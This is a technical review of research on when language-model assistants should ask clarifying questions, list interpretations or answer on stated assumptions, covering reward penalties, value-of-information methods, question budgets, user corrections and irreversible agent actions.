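A clarifying question tells the model which team the user means. It doesn't tell the model how many titles that team won. Suppose the model knows each record with probability $k$. Guessing then has an accuracy of $70k$, and asking or listing has $100k$. Asking adds $30k$ points, so it beats guessing only if

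$$30k > \alpha$$

At α = 20, asking scores higher than guessing only if the model knows the answer more than two thirds of the time. With $k$ at 0.5 and β at 5, guessing scores 35 − 15 = 20 and asking scores 50 − 20 − 15 = 15. The request is as ambiguous as before, but the model is now right to guess, because too often it wouldn't know the answer even after asking.

If the model is more likely to know one record than the other, only its probability of knowing the women's record matters when comparing guessing with asking, because users who meant the men's team get the same answer either way.

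Berant and colleagues state the general rule in terms of δ, the accuracy that a response adds over a direct answer. Asking one question is worthwhile if δ is greater than α, and listing is worthwhile if δ is greater than β times the number of extra words. The rule does not depend on whether the request is ambiguous, so a question about a clear request is also worthwhile if the reply improves the answer's accuracy by more than α.

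### Training a model to use the prices

The model being trained is Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and an untrained copy of it plays the user. Each sampled conversation has a randomly chosen penalty per question (0, 2 or 20) and per word (0.1, 0.7 or 5). Berant and colleagues discard conversations in which the answer scored too low or the user ignored what the model said. From the rest, they select training examples in the two steps already described, but separately for each pair of penalties. They first find the sequence of actions with the best average reward, then select its best conversation for each reading. The model may ask at most one question, so the possible sequences are: answer, list, ask and then answer, or ask and then list.

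They repeat the procedure for three rounds, each time sampling from the newly trained model. The same request can appear in the training data with a question under one pair of penalties and a list under another, which teaches the model to base its response on the numbers in the prompt.

Choosing by average reward is meant to keep lucky guesses from being selected, but the order of the steps may partly undermine this. The published algorithm discards low-scoring conversations before it calculates the averages. Suppose the model guesses "two" in half of its conversations and "none" in the other half. The filter keeps only the "two" guesses for a user who meant the men's team, and only the "none" guesses for a user who meant the women's team. Guessing then always appears to be right. The effect could be large, because on AmbigQA the filter removed 66% of conversations for low scores in the first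 round and 52% in the third. A designer who copies the method can avoid this problem by calculating the averages before discarding conversations.

Berant and colleagues tested the effect of choosing by average after one round of training. Without it, the reward on ambiguous AmbigQA requests was −11.5 instead of 2.0, although F1 was slightly higher (18.4 compared with 17.3). The model trained without averages lost almost twice as many points for asking questions and using words. One possible reason is that Gemma can rarely answer these questions correctly, so the top-scoring conversation is often whichever one happened to reach a correct answer, however long it took. On PACIFIC, where the answer is in a document, averaging made a difference of only one point.

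In another test, they trained the model only on which action to take, leaving out the text of its questions and answers. F1 on ambiguous AmbigQA requests fell to 6.8, below the untrained model's 16.2. The choice of action seems hard to train separately from the text of the questions and answers.

### Results on AmbigQA and PACIFIC

The evaluation used 382 AmbigQA questions and 640 PACIFIC questions. Besides the trained model, Berant and colleagues tested untrained Gemma with a prompt that explained the reward, with and without written reasoning before each action. They also forced the untrained model to respond in the same way every time. The figures below are averages over all nine pairs of prices:

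| Dataset | System | Reward, ambiguous | F1, ambiguous | Reward, clear | F1, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Prompted | −34.5 | 16.2 | −15.0 | 33.1 |
| | Prompted, with reasoning | −20.1 | 16.4 | −5.0 | 29.1 |
| | Always answers directly | 1.3 | 14.3 | 26.7 | 35.6 |
| | Always asks | −9.6 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 31.9 |
| | Always lists | −46.5 | 15.7 | −25.4 | 33.8 |
| | Trained | 6.6 | 19.9 | 31.4 | 41.3 |
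| PACIFIC | Prompted | 11.5 | 55.3 | 42.4 | 69.5 |
| | Prompted, with reasoning | 33.0 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 68.4 |
| | Always answers directly | 42.4 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| | Always asks | 45.5 | 62.7 | 46.9 | 68.9 |
| | Always lists | −21.4 | 54.6 | −4.0 | 63.3 |
| | Trained | 54.3 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 79.5 |

The forced responses illustrate the rule about δ and α. On ambiguous AmbigQA requests, asking added 2 points of F1 over answering directly, but the average penalty for a question was 7.3, so the reward fell. On ambiguous PACIFIC requests, asking added about 10 points of F1 and the reward rose by 3. On clear PACIFIC requests, asking lowered F1 by almost 3 points and the reward fell by 10. Whether asking raised the reward on ambiguous requests depended mostly on whether the model could find the answer once it knew the intended reading.

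Listing did much worse than in the Louisville example. We estimate from the gap between F1 and reward that the forced lists on AmbigQA averaged about 32 words, compared with 7 for a direct answer. They added only 1.3 points of F1, which didn't offset even the lowest per-word penalty. Gemma probably listed readings that the annotators hadn't, or gave wrong answers for the right readings.

The trained model earned the highest reward in every column. It also responded differently to ambiguous and clear requests:

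| Dataset | System | Asks, ambiguous | Asks, clear | Lists, ambiguous | Lists, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Prompted | 66.8% | 64.8% | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| | Prompted, with reasoning | 53.9% | 48.3% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| | Trained | 40.3% | 26.5% | 18.2% | 14.0% |
| PACIFIC | Prompted | 18.0% | 4.8% | 47.2% | 19.2% |
| | Prompted, with reasoning | 16.5% | 4.9% | 16.2% | 7.2% |
| | Trained | 42.9% | 20.6% | 14.6% | 9.3% |

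A conversation counts as both asking and listing if the model asks a question and then gives a list. On AmbigQA, the prompted model asked about clear requests almost as often as ambiguous ones. Training cut both rates and widened the gap between them to 14 points. On PACIFIC, training made the model ask more often, including on clear requests, where the rate rose from 5% to 21%.

The reward does not penalize some of this over-asking, because α is 0 in a third of the conversations. Berant and colleagues also calculated how often the trained model would ask if it always used the sequence that turned out best in hindsight. It would still ask on 20.0% of clear AmbigQA requests and 15.6% of clear PACIFIC ones. A designer who wants the model to ask nothing about clear requests should leave out α = 0.

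Better choices account for only part of the improvement, because the model also learns from the good answers in its training data. Compared with always answering directly, the trained model gained 5.6 points of F1 on ambiguous AmbigQA requests and 5.7 on clear ones, where there should be little to disambiguate. A fine-tuned baseline called Answer-FT, which answered at least 93% of the clear AmbigQA requests directly, scored 31.0 on them, almost the same as the trained model's 31.4. Choosing well does seem to matter on ambiguous requests, where Answer-FT scored 3.6 on AmbigQA and 13.6 on PACIFIC, compared with the trained model's 6.6 and 54.3.

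The trained model also asked better questions. In one PACIFIC example, a table lists "transition costs and project assets" under two categories, and the user wants the year the amount was below 100 million. The prompted model asked, "What do you mean by less than 100 million?" and then gave the wrong year. The trained model asked which category the user meant and gave the right year.

A similar example from AmbigQA shows a weakness in the accuracy measure. The user asks when Frontier took over Verizon's business in California. The trained model sensibly asked which takeover the user meant, then answered "April 1, 2017". The reference answer is April 1, 2016, but the wrong date still gets an F1 of 67 because two of the three words match.

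### Whether models respond to the prices

Berant and colleagues also looked at how the model's behaviour changed with α and β, because the averages don't show whether a model responds to them. On both datasets, the trained model asked less as α rose and listed less as β rose. The same trends held at values not used in training, where its rates of asking and listing fell between those for the neighbouring values.

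Prompted models didn't adjust correctly to the penalties for asking questions and using words. On AmbigQA, prompted Gemma asked more often when the penalty for questions rose and gave more lists when the penalty for words rose. When it reasoned in writing before each action, its rates of asking and listing stayed about the same regardless of the penalties. On PACIFIC, they stayed about the same with or without the reasoning. The model had the information it needed, because the prompt included worked examples and an explanation that the penalties are subtracted from the reward. Newer models may handle such penalties better, but developers should measure whether stating a penalty in the prompt changes behaviour in the right direction.

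Smaller models can also learn to respond to these penalties. After one round of training on PACIFIC, Gemma 2 2B asked in 35.4% of conversations when questions carried no penalty, 29.4% at a penalty of 2 and 12.2% at a penalty of 20. Qwen3 4B, which reasons before it responds, also asked less as the penalty rose, but its rate fell only from 6.3% to 2.5%. Most of its improvement in reward came from shorter answers. Its reward on ambiguous requests rose from −265.9 to 3.8, and the starting figure implies answers of around 150 words.

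### Equal odds, hand-set prices and a single question

Treating all readings as equally likely, as Berant and colleagues do, also changes how well the model has to know the answers before asking beats guessing. For Louisville, it raises the gain from asking from $30k$ to $50k$. At α = 20, asking then beats guessing whenever $k$ is above 0.4, but with the real odds, $k$ would have to be above two thirds. A model that knows the answer half the time would therefore learn to ask, even though with real users, ignoring the penalty for words, it would score 30 points by asking and 35 by guessing.

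The designer also has to choose the penalties. Setting α to 20 means treating one question as bothering the user as much as a 20-point drop in accuracy, an assumption Berant and colleagues don't test. They suggest inferring the penalties from users' preferences or feedback, but leave this to future work.

The penalties also have to reflect how much a mistake matters, because accuracy runs from 0 to 100 whatever the task. Suppose deleting the wrong files is ten times as bad as giving the wrong basketball record. The designer could raise the maximum accuracy score to 1,000 for the deletion or, equivalently, divide both penalties by ten. Asking about the files would then take off 2 points instead of 20, and the model should ask even if there is only a 5% chance that the user meant something else.

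Finally, the model is allowed only one question. Berant and colleagues say that their requests typically have one aspect of ambiguity, but an example in their own prompt has two. A user asks when "the first Harry Potter" came out, and the model asks whether the user means the book or the film, and then which country. If the four combinations are equally likely, one question raises the chance of a correct answer from 25% to 50%, and two raise it to 100%. At α = 20, and again ignoring the penalty for words, asking once and then guessing earns 30, while asking twice earns 60. A model trained with a limit of one question never gets the reward for asking twice. It can only ask once and then list the remaining answers, which works well when the penalty per word is small.

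### Estimating the value of a question at run time

A developer can also leave the model's training alone and calculate, for each request, whether a question is worth asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, do this with a quantity from decision theory. The model first writes down a probability $b(\theta)$ for each thing $\theta$ that the user might want. If $U(\theta, a)$ is the benefit of action $a$ to a user who wants $\theta$, the best the model can do without asking is

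$$V(b) = \max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

The model then proposes a few questions. For each question $q$, it predicts how likely each reply $y$ is and what its probabilities would become after hearing it, written $b_y$. The value of information is the expected improvement:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The model asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds $c$, the penalty for asking a question. Otherwise it acts. After each reply, it repeats the calculation.

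If a correct answer is worth 1 in the Louisville example, guessing the men's team is worth 0.7. Asking "The men's team or the women's?" lets the model always answer correctly, so the question is worth 0.3. This is the same comparison as δ against α, but made separately for each question during the conversation.

By the same calculation, an informative question can have no value. Suppose the model asks, "Did you watch them play last year?" Half of users say yes, which raises the probability of the men's team to 0.9, and half say no, which lowers it to 0.5. After either reply, the model can do no better than guess the men's team, so its average accuracy is still 0.7.

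Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In two of them, the model asked yes-or-no questions to identify either one of 100 animals or one of 15 diseases. A correct animal guess was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In the other two, the model recommended a flight based on a user's past choices, or shopped online for a user who had left out details such as size and colour.

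Researchers compared the value-of-information method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when needed, and stopping once the model states a certain level of confidence. Confidence rules ignore the consequences of a wrong answer. In one of two published examples, a model that stopped at 90% confidence asked 17 questions to identify an alpaca, while the value-of-information method reached the same answer with about half as many. In the other, a medical case, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information method asked four more and got it right.

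The overall results are less clear. For Gemini on the combined animal and medical task, Dong and colleagues varied the cost of a question and compared the method with the best of the alternatives at each cost, after trying nine settings:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stops at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
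| 0.02 | Stops at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Stops at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | Never asks | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues describe the method as matching or beating the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, with gains of up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings". But that gain comes from the middle of the cost range, and the method lost at the two highest costs. At a cost of 0.20, it kept asking even though the questions' total cost exceeded the gain from asking them. The comparison favors the alternatives in one respect, because their settings were chosen after the fact and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to use. With GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.01, asking 20 questions every time scored slightly higher on this task than the value-of-information method (14.40 compared with 14.14).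 At a cost of 0.05, the same rule scored only 6.00, while the value-of-information method scored about 9.1.

A likely reason for the extra questions is that the model's probabilities were wrong. Dong and colleagues found that its stated probabilities matched its accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases. The opposite error, too much confidence in one reading, makes a model ask too little. If it estimates that 95% of people mean Louisville's men's team, its estimated gain from asking is only 0.05. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, it will guess and satisfy 70% of users, for an average score of 0.7, when asking would have scored 0.9.

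The method also looks only one question ahead. Suppose "the first Harry Potter" has four equally likely meanings and each question carries a penalty of 0.3. Asking whether the user means the book or the film raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.5. That gain is smaller than the penalty, so the model guesses. But asking both questions needed to identify the meaning would score 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is better than the 0.25 expected from guessing.

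Unlike Berant and colleagues' training, the method doesn't assume equal odds, because the model estimates the probabilities itself. It also allows more than one question. Dong and colleagues call their method "parameter-free", but someone still has to set $c$, the penalty for asking, and the benefit of each outcome. The experiments relied on a fixed set of possible actions and on questions with a few possible replies. Each decision takes many extra calls to the model, which has to simulate every reply to every candidate question.

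### A fixed budget of interruptions

A developer who can't quantify the downside of asking a question may still be able to say how many are too many. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent ask up to $N$ questions per task. After that, the system refuses further questions and tells the agent to continue with what it knows. Exchanges that the task requires, such as checking a customer's identity, don't count toward the limit.

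They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, on customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telephone company, and on online shopping. The simulated users started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Without a limit, agents asked 2.84 questions per session on average. The budgets had these effects:

| Budget | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of reward, points out of 100 | Share kept of the gain from asking |
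|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues also report that the budgets preserved 86 to 94% of the total reward. That figure makes the budgets look better than they are, because agents that never asked already earned most of that reward. The last column is a better measure of what agents lose under the limit. Telling agents in the prompt to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16%, so enforcing the limit seems to matter.

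The attention cost counts 1 unit for each question, plus up to 1 more if the question is hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking, for example because the user had already given the answer. A language model does the scoring. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, and in 75% of the judgements that weren't ties, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring. Scoring only whether the questions were worth asking predicted their judgements almost as well (73.6%), while the number of words in the questions was hardly better than chance (56.7%). If this holds for real users, a designer could improve on α by penalizing avoidable questions more than necessary ones.

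The results also suggest roughly how much a user must value their attention for a budget to be worthwhile. The questions that agents asked beyond a limit of three earned about 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, so a user who would give up more than about 2 points to avoid one unit is better off with the limit. Unrestricted questions took about 1.6 units each, so the break-even penalty is roughly 3 points per question. This is just above the middle penalty of 2 that Berant and colleagues used and far below their penalty of 20. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ. Still, asking added only about 5 points per question here, so with a penalty of 20, most of these agents would have done best never to ask.

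The best question budget varies by model. On the telephone company's tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over never asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points. When Zhang and colleagues valued each unit of attention at 3 points, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

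A budget also doesn't determine which questions the agent asks. Zhang and colleagues added a value-of-information check to the same budgets, using three GPT models. The agents asked about as often as before, but with attention use held equal, their reward was 4.6 points lower, and the judge rated their questions as less valuable. Zhang and colleagues point out that this isn't a fair test of Dong and colleagues' method. The version tested here measures how much a reply would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, not the benefit of the final action. The model's value estimates were also poor, with no correlation to the judge's ratings among the questions that the original version of the check approved.

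Checking each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said worked better. It reduced the demand on attention by another 13% and lowered the reward by less than a point. The same check without the record lowered the reward with an equal demand on attention.

An agent can get around a limit on messages by putting several questions into one. The messages in these experiments contained about two questions each. Combining questions may have been useful in the shopping tasks, because users held back about seven requirements on average and even agents without a limit discovered only 31% of them.

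Zhang and colleagues applied their budgets to models only after training. If a budget were used alone during training, it would allow the first $N$ questions without penalty and forbid the rest. The model would then learn to ask whenever a reply might improve its answer, even when 99% of users mean the same thing. A designer who wants a firm limit without this habit can refuse questions beyond the budget and give a small penalty for each one within it.

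## Answering on a stated assumption

A model still has to answer when it has no questions left or when asking isn't worthwhile. "Assuming you mean the men's team, two" is more useful than "Two" to a user who meant the women's team, but most rewards score both the same because the episode ends with the answer, before the user can say "I meant the women's team."

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work on clarification generally ends the conversation there, citing Zhang, Knox and Choi's training method as an example.

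Models sometimes state an assumption anyway, and the statement can be very short. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions, GPT-5.4-mini named Edmund Gwenn and put "(1947)" after the title. A user who was thinking of the 1994 remake can tell from the year that the answer is about a different version.

### Adding a correction turn

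A designer can fix this by letting the simulated user reply to the answer. The program draws a hidden intent and gives it to the simulated user, as before. After the model answers, the simulated user judges whether the answer fits that intent. If it does, the episode ends; otherwise, the user sends a short correction and the model answers again. The grader scores the final answer and subtracts a penalty for any correction.

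This favours stated assumptions only if the simulated user does not know the reference answer. A simulated user who knows that the women's team has no titles will reject "two" whether or not the model names a team, so both responses again earn the same reward. A user who knows only that it meant the women's team has no reason to reject a bare "two", but can reject "Assuming you mean the men's team, two." The language model playing the user may still know the record from its own training. Asking about documents that were not in its training data would avoid this.

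Training should also penalize the model when the user has to correct it. Without that penalty, if the user always notices a mistake, the model eventually gets the full reward whatever it answers first. Training then gives it no incentive to ask a clarifying question, or even to try the most common reading first.

A correction turn only makes sense when the user has an intent. In a several-readings episode, nobody meant "the other one".

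### What going ahead is worth

The value of answering without asking depends on four quantities. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's reading is right, $d$ the chance that the user notices a wrong reading, $\kappa$ the effort of correcting it, and $L$ the loss if it goes unnoticed. A correct answer is worth 1.

With probability $p$, the model has the right reading and earns 1. Otherwise, the user notices with probability $d$, corrects the model and gets the right answer, which is worth $1-\kappa$. With probability $1-d$, the user doesn't notice and loses $L$ by relying on the wrong answer. The average is

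$$V = p + (1-p)\left[d(1-\kappa) - (1-d)L\right]$$

This assumes that the model knows the answer to every reading and needs only one correction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p$ is 0.7, $\kappa$ is 0.2 and $L$ is 1. Suppose also that users notice 90% of errors when the model states its assumption and 30% when it doesn't. Then

$$V_{\text{stated}} = 0.7 + 0.3\,(0.9 \cdot 0.8 - 0.1 \cdot 1) = 0.886$$

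$$V_{\text{silent}} = 0.7 + 0.3\,(0.3 \cdot 0.8 - 0.7 \cdot 1) = 0.562$$

If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, it scores 0.9, slightly better than answering on a stated assumption. The table also shows results for the case where an unnoticed error does no harm beyond leaving the user without a correct answer ($L = 0$). The last column gives the share of users who must have the model's reading in mind for going ahead to beat asking when $L = 1$.

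| Response | Errors noticed | Value, $L=1$ | Value, $L=0$ | Share needed to beat asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | 30% | 0.562 | 0.772 | 93% |
| Stated assumption | 90% | 0.886 | 0.916 | 74% |
| Asking | – | 0.900 | 0.900 | – |

With these numbers, a model that states its assumption can answer many requests where a silent guess would be too risky. For example, when 80% of users share a reading, the model should answer if it will say which reading it took, and otherwise ask the user what they meant.

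If an episode ends at the answer and errors score 0, the formula reduces to $p$. Both ways of going ahead then earn 0.7, so the reward no longer includes the 0.324 difference between them.

### An experiment with user corrections

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared episodes with and without a correction turn. They used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions drawn from Min and colleagues' data. Each question has a list of conditions that describe what the user might have meant. The test set has 200 questions and 380 pairs of a question and an intended meaning.

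GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. In one version, the episode ended after the model's answer. In the other, the simulated user received its original question, its intended meaning and the model's answer, then replied "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the answer fitted that meaning. If it replied "no", it also wrote a one-sentence correction, which it was instructed to do without revealing or hinting at the answer.

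Their method, REVOIR, does no training. Like Dong and colleagues' method, it estimates at run time whether a question is worth asking, but it also estimates what the model would learn from a correction. A language model proposes five readings and gives each a weight $w_n$, with the weights adding up to 1. It also proposes five questions and simulates a user's reply to each question under each reading. When the user can send corrections, the value of answering now is roughly

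$$V_{\text{act}} \approx R + \left(1-\max_n w_n\right)\sum_n w_n\,(R_n - C_n)$$

where $R$ is the expected score of the current answer, $R_n$ is the expected score of the next answer after a correction from a user with reading $n$, and $C_n$ is the cost of that correction. The method asks if the best question has a higher value than this.

Suppose the weights for Louisville are 0.7 and 0.3, and the invented penalties are still 0.2 for a correction and 0.1 for a question. Asking is then worth 0.9. Answering is worth only 0.7 if the answer ends the episode, so the method has the model ask. If the user can send a correction, answering is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, so the method has the model answer.

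The formula for $V$ also gives that 0.94 when $d$ is 1. REVOIR in effect treats every misreading as one the user notices, whether the guess is silent or stated, so there is no incentive to tell the user which reading it took.

The baselines were:

- an information-gain version of REVOIR, which values a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's meaning, even if the answer wouldn't improve
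- an entropy rule, which asks until the weights are concentrated enough on a few readings
- ReAct, a common prompting method in which the model reasons in writing and decides for itself whether to ask
- a fine-tuned model, which learned when to ask from a teacher that could see the correct answer
- a direct answer with no questions or corrections

A language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two rows are averages over the seven word budgets that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried. Messages within a budget carried no penalty.

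| Method | Questions, answer ends episode | Score | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 4.2 | 0.546 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.566 |
| Information gain | 6.3 | 0.531 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 0.564 |
| Entropy rule | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Fine-tuned, asks more often | 3.3 | 0.451 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.493 |
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

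REVOIR asked about half as many questions and scored slightly higher when users could correct it than when they couldn't. Its advantage over most of the other methods was that it needed fewer questions and corrections. ReAct reached the same score but needed about five in total, compared with 3.3 for REVOIR. At the smallest word budget, though, allowing corrections raised REVOIR's total from 1.9 to 2.2, because the corrections outnumbered the questions it no longer asked.

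The differences in score look small partly because the scale is narrow in practice. Even a model that saw the correct answer and paraphrased it scored only 0.619. When the answer ended the episode, the fine-tuned model did worse than direct answering did, so learning to ask seems to have harmed its answers.

The experiment lacks the most useful baseline here, a model that answers first and relies entirely on corrections. The direct-answer model never received corrections, so its score is the same in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to relying entirely on corrections when users could provide them, since it almost stopped asking questions under every method except information gain.

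More reasoning didn't lead GPT-5.4-mini to seek more clarification. Above the low reasoning setting, ReAct asked very few questions, and its scores rose only slightly and inconsistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of checking whether it has understood the request.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, apparently because they covered several readings at once. For the question about Santa, it listed actors from four versions of the story and mentioned a fifth in brackets. This shows a weakness in the scoring, which had no penalty for length and so favored a list over an answer based on one stated assumption.

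### Whether people notice a wrong reading

The case for going ahead depends heavily on $d$, the chance that the user notices. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gathered some evidence on this when they compared their simulated user with people. Nine annotators from their university read finished conversations in the role of the user. They saw the user's intended meaning but not the correct answer, and judged whether the model's last answer would have satisfied them.

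People and the simulated user agreed on 72 of 89 conversations (81%), but people rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. In six of the disagreements, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with the meaning the annotator was supposed to have in mind.

If the eight shared rejections were also misreadings, people noticed 8 of 14 misreadings, or 57%. This is a very rough estimate from a handful of cases, and it doesn't separate stated assumptions from silent guesses. With $d$ at 0.57 and the other invented numbers unchanged, going ahead on the Louisville question is worth 0.71, and asking is worth 0.9. A simulated user that catches more mistakes than people do would train a model to go ahead too often.

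Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an inattentive user, who answered some clarifying questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still did well. But these replies only reduce the information the user gives and don't make the user overlook a wrong answer, so the test provides little evidence about $d$.

A designer could measure $d$ by giving people pairs of wrong answers that differ only in whether they state the reading they assume. The designer could then have the simulated user notice each kind of wrong answer as often as people rejected it.

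### Actions that cannot be undone

The same calculation helps an agent decide when to act on an assumption. Suppose a user asks for a message inviting colleagues to lunch but doesn't say how formal it should be. The agent can write an informal draft and say that it assumed an informal tone. The user will read the draft before sending it, so $d$ is high, and asking for a more formal version takes little effort. The agent could also write both versions, since an unused draft does no harm.

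Sending the message is different, because a correction arrives too late. The same is true of a payment that the bank won't return or a deletion with no backup. When a correction can't repair anything, the user loses $L$ whether or not they notice, and the value of going ahead becomes

$$V = p - (1-p)L$$

When an action can't be undone, it no longer helps if the user notices a wrong assumption. If a model says "I assumed you meant backups more than a month old, so I deleted those", the user learns of the assumption only after the backups are gone. Suppose $p$, the share of users who mean those backups, is 0.7, a correct deletion is worth 1, and a wrong one has an invented loss of 10. Acting is then worth −2.3. Asking, with a penalty of 0.1, is better unless more than 99% of users mean the same thing.

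The agent can still state its assumption before acting and wait for approval, which amounts to asking. Or it can act on the assumption in a way the user can reverse, such as by moving the old backups to a folder that empties after 30 days, saving the message as a draft, or scheduling the payment for the next day. This gives the user time to object, but only if they see the stated assumption in that time. A line in the middle of a long activity log may not be enough.

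Training episodes need to reproduce these consequences. If the program restores the deleted files before the agent tries again, the agent learns to treat a deletion as no harder to correct than a draft. The files should stay deleted after the correction, and the grader should score the final state of the folder as well as the agent's last message.

In long tasks, a wrong assumption becomes harder to correct as the agent builds on it. If the user discovers the misreading after three hours rather than two minutes, most of the work may be useless. The agent should therefore state its assumptions early.

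Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version of REVOIR that asks all its questions before acting. The tasks came from ADAPT, a text simulation of a household with more than 230 objects. An agent might have to make an omelet for breakfast without knowing that the user wants non-dairy milk or likes drinks served first. The score was the share of the user's preferences that the final state satisfied. All agents used Llama 3.1 70B or a fine-tuned version of it.

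Without examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% of preferences for one group of simulated users and 49.5% for another. An agent that always asked did about as well but asked eleven times as many questions. With examples from the first group in its prompt, REVOIR reached 58.8% and 56.0%, compared with about 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, which used about five times as many questions. Examples of what other people wanted seem to have helped the agent make better assumptions. But the episodes ended when the agent finished, so the user could not correct a wrong assumption, such as which milk to use in an omelet. The results therefore don't show how an agent should use corrections.

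*Ask Less, Ask Better* gives a rough idea of what agents lose when they have to continue a research task with incomplete information. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on searches in which the simulated user withheld between 2 and 20 clues and revealed one per question. The agents scored 32.7 out of 100 with unlimited questions, and averaged 29.6 with limits of one to eight questions, after which they had to continue without asking.

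Prompting the agents to ask sparingly worked better than the limits on these tasks, scoring 31.7 with about the same demand on the user's attention. In customer service, the limits had reduced that demand far more than the prompt did. An agent that can identify which clues it lacks could also list its assumptions beside its answer, but the experiment gave the user no turn in which to correct them.

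A designer can exempt confirmations of irreversible actions from such a limit, as Zhang and colleagues did with exchanges that the task required. If the agent has to confirm every deletion or payment, and confirming carries no penalty and doesn't count toward the limit, the agent has no incentive to save a question by guessing. But it would also have to confirm deletions that the user had already described exactly, so the designer may want to restrict the exemption to cases where different readings of the request lead to different actions.

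### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

AI developers also write down how they want their models to handle such choices. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in an early version. Guidelines rank below instructions from developers and users in the order of authority that OpenAI published in September 2025, so a developer who wants an assistant that never asks questions can override this one.

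The September 2025 revision added principles for agents. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an agent should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly, including the costs it may incur. It should also minimize irreversible actions, disclose them, and prefer actions the user can reverse. In the formula, reversible actions lower the cost of a correction, and disclosure raises the chance that the user notices an error.

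In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Here, it would ask before deleting anything, but would rarely need to ask before sorting the files into folders, provided it says where it put them.

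OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. The new version organizes the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. It also changes the guidance on side effects and some default behaviours, so the wording of the 2025 versions may no longer apply.

GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in March 2026, can show a plan when it starts working, so the user can correct an assumption before the answer is finished. A training episode could copy this by letting the simulated user interrupt after reading the plan. The penalty for a correction could then start low and rise with the amount of work the model has to redo.

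The published guidance leaves the designer to decide when a question is "appropriate". In a reward, this means setting penalties for asking a question, for needing a correction, and for making a mistake that goes unnoticed.

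## What tests of the trained models show

Two trained models can handle the same ambiguous request differently because their training episodes were built differently, or because they started from different base models, were trained on different amounts of data or were scored by different rules. An experiment can attribute the difference to the episodes only if it holds the other factors fixed. The closest published comparison of the two ways of building episodes is between ACT, which trains a model to ask, and IntentRL, which trains it to list.

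### How ACT teaches a model to ask

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun et al., 2025) introduces ACT (Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training), which builds on DPO. In each preference pair, one response asks a clarifying question and the other answers. For example, a user wants to know a company's recorded investment for the Americas, but the table gives 3,419 for leases and 6,726 for loans. The dataset's own response is a clarifying question, so that is preferred, and Gemini Ultra writes a direct answer to be rejected. For a clear request, the answer is preferred and a question is rejected.

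Training then updates each pair:

1. The model writes its own response, and a second language model classifies it as a question or an answer.
2. If the dataset's response took the other action, the model's response becomes the new rejected one.
3. If the actions match, the conversation continues. A simulated user, working from a summary of what the user wants, replies to the model's questions until it answers.
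4. If the final answer is close enough to the reference answer, the whole conversation becomes the preferred response. Otherwise it becomes the rejected one.

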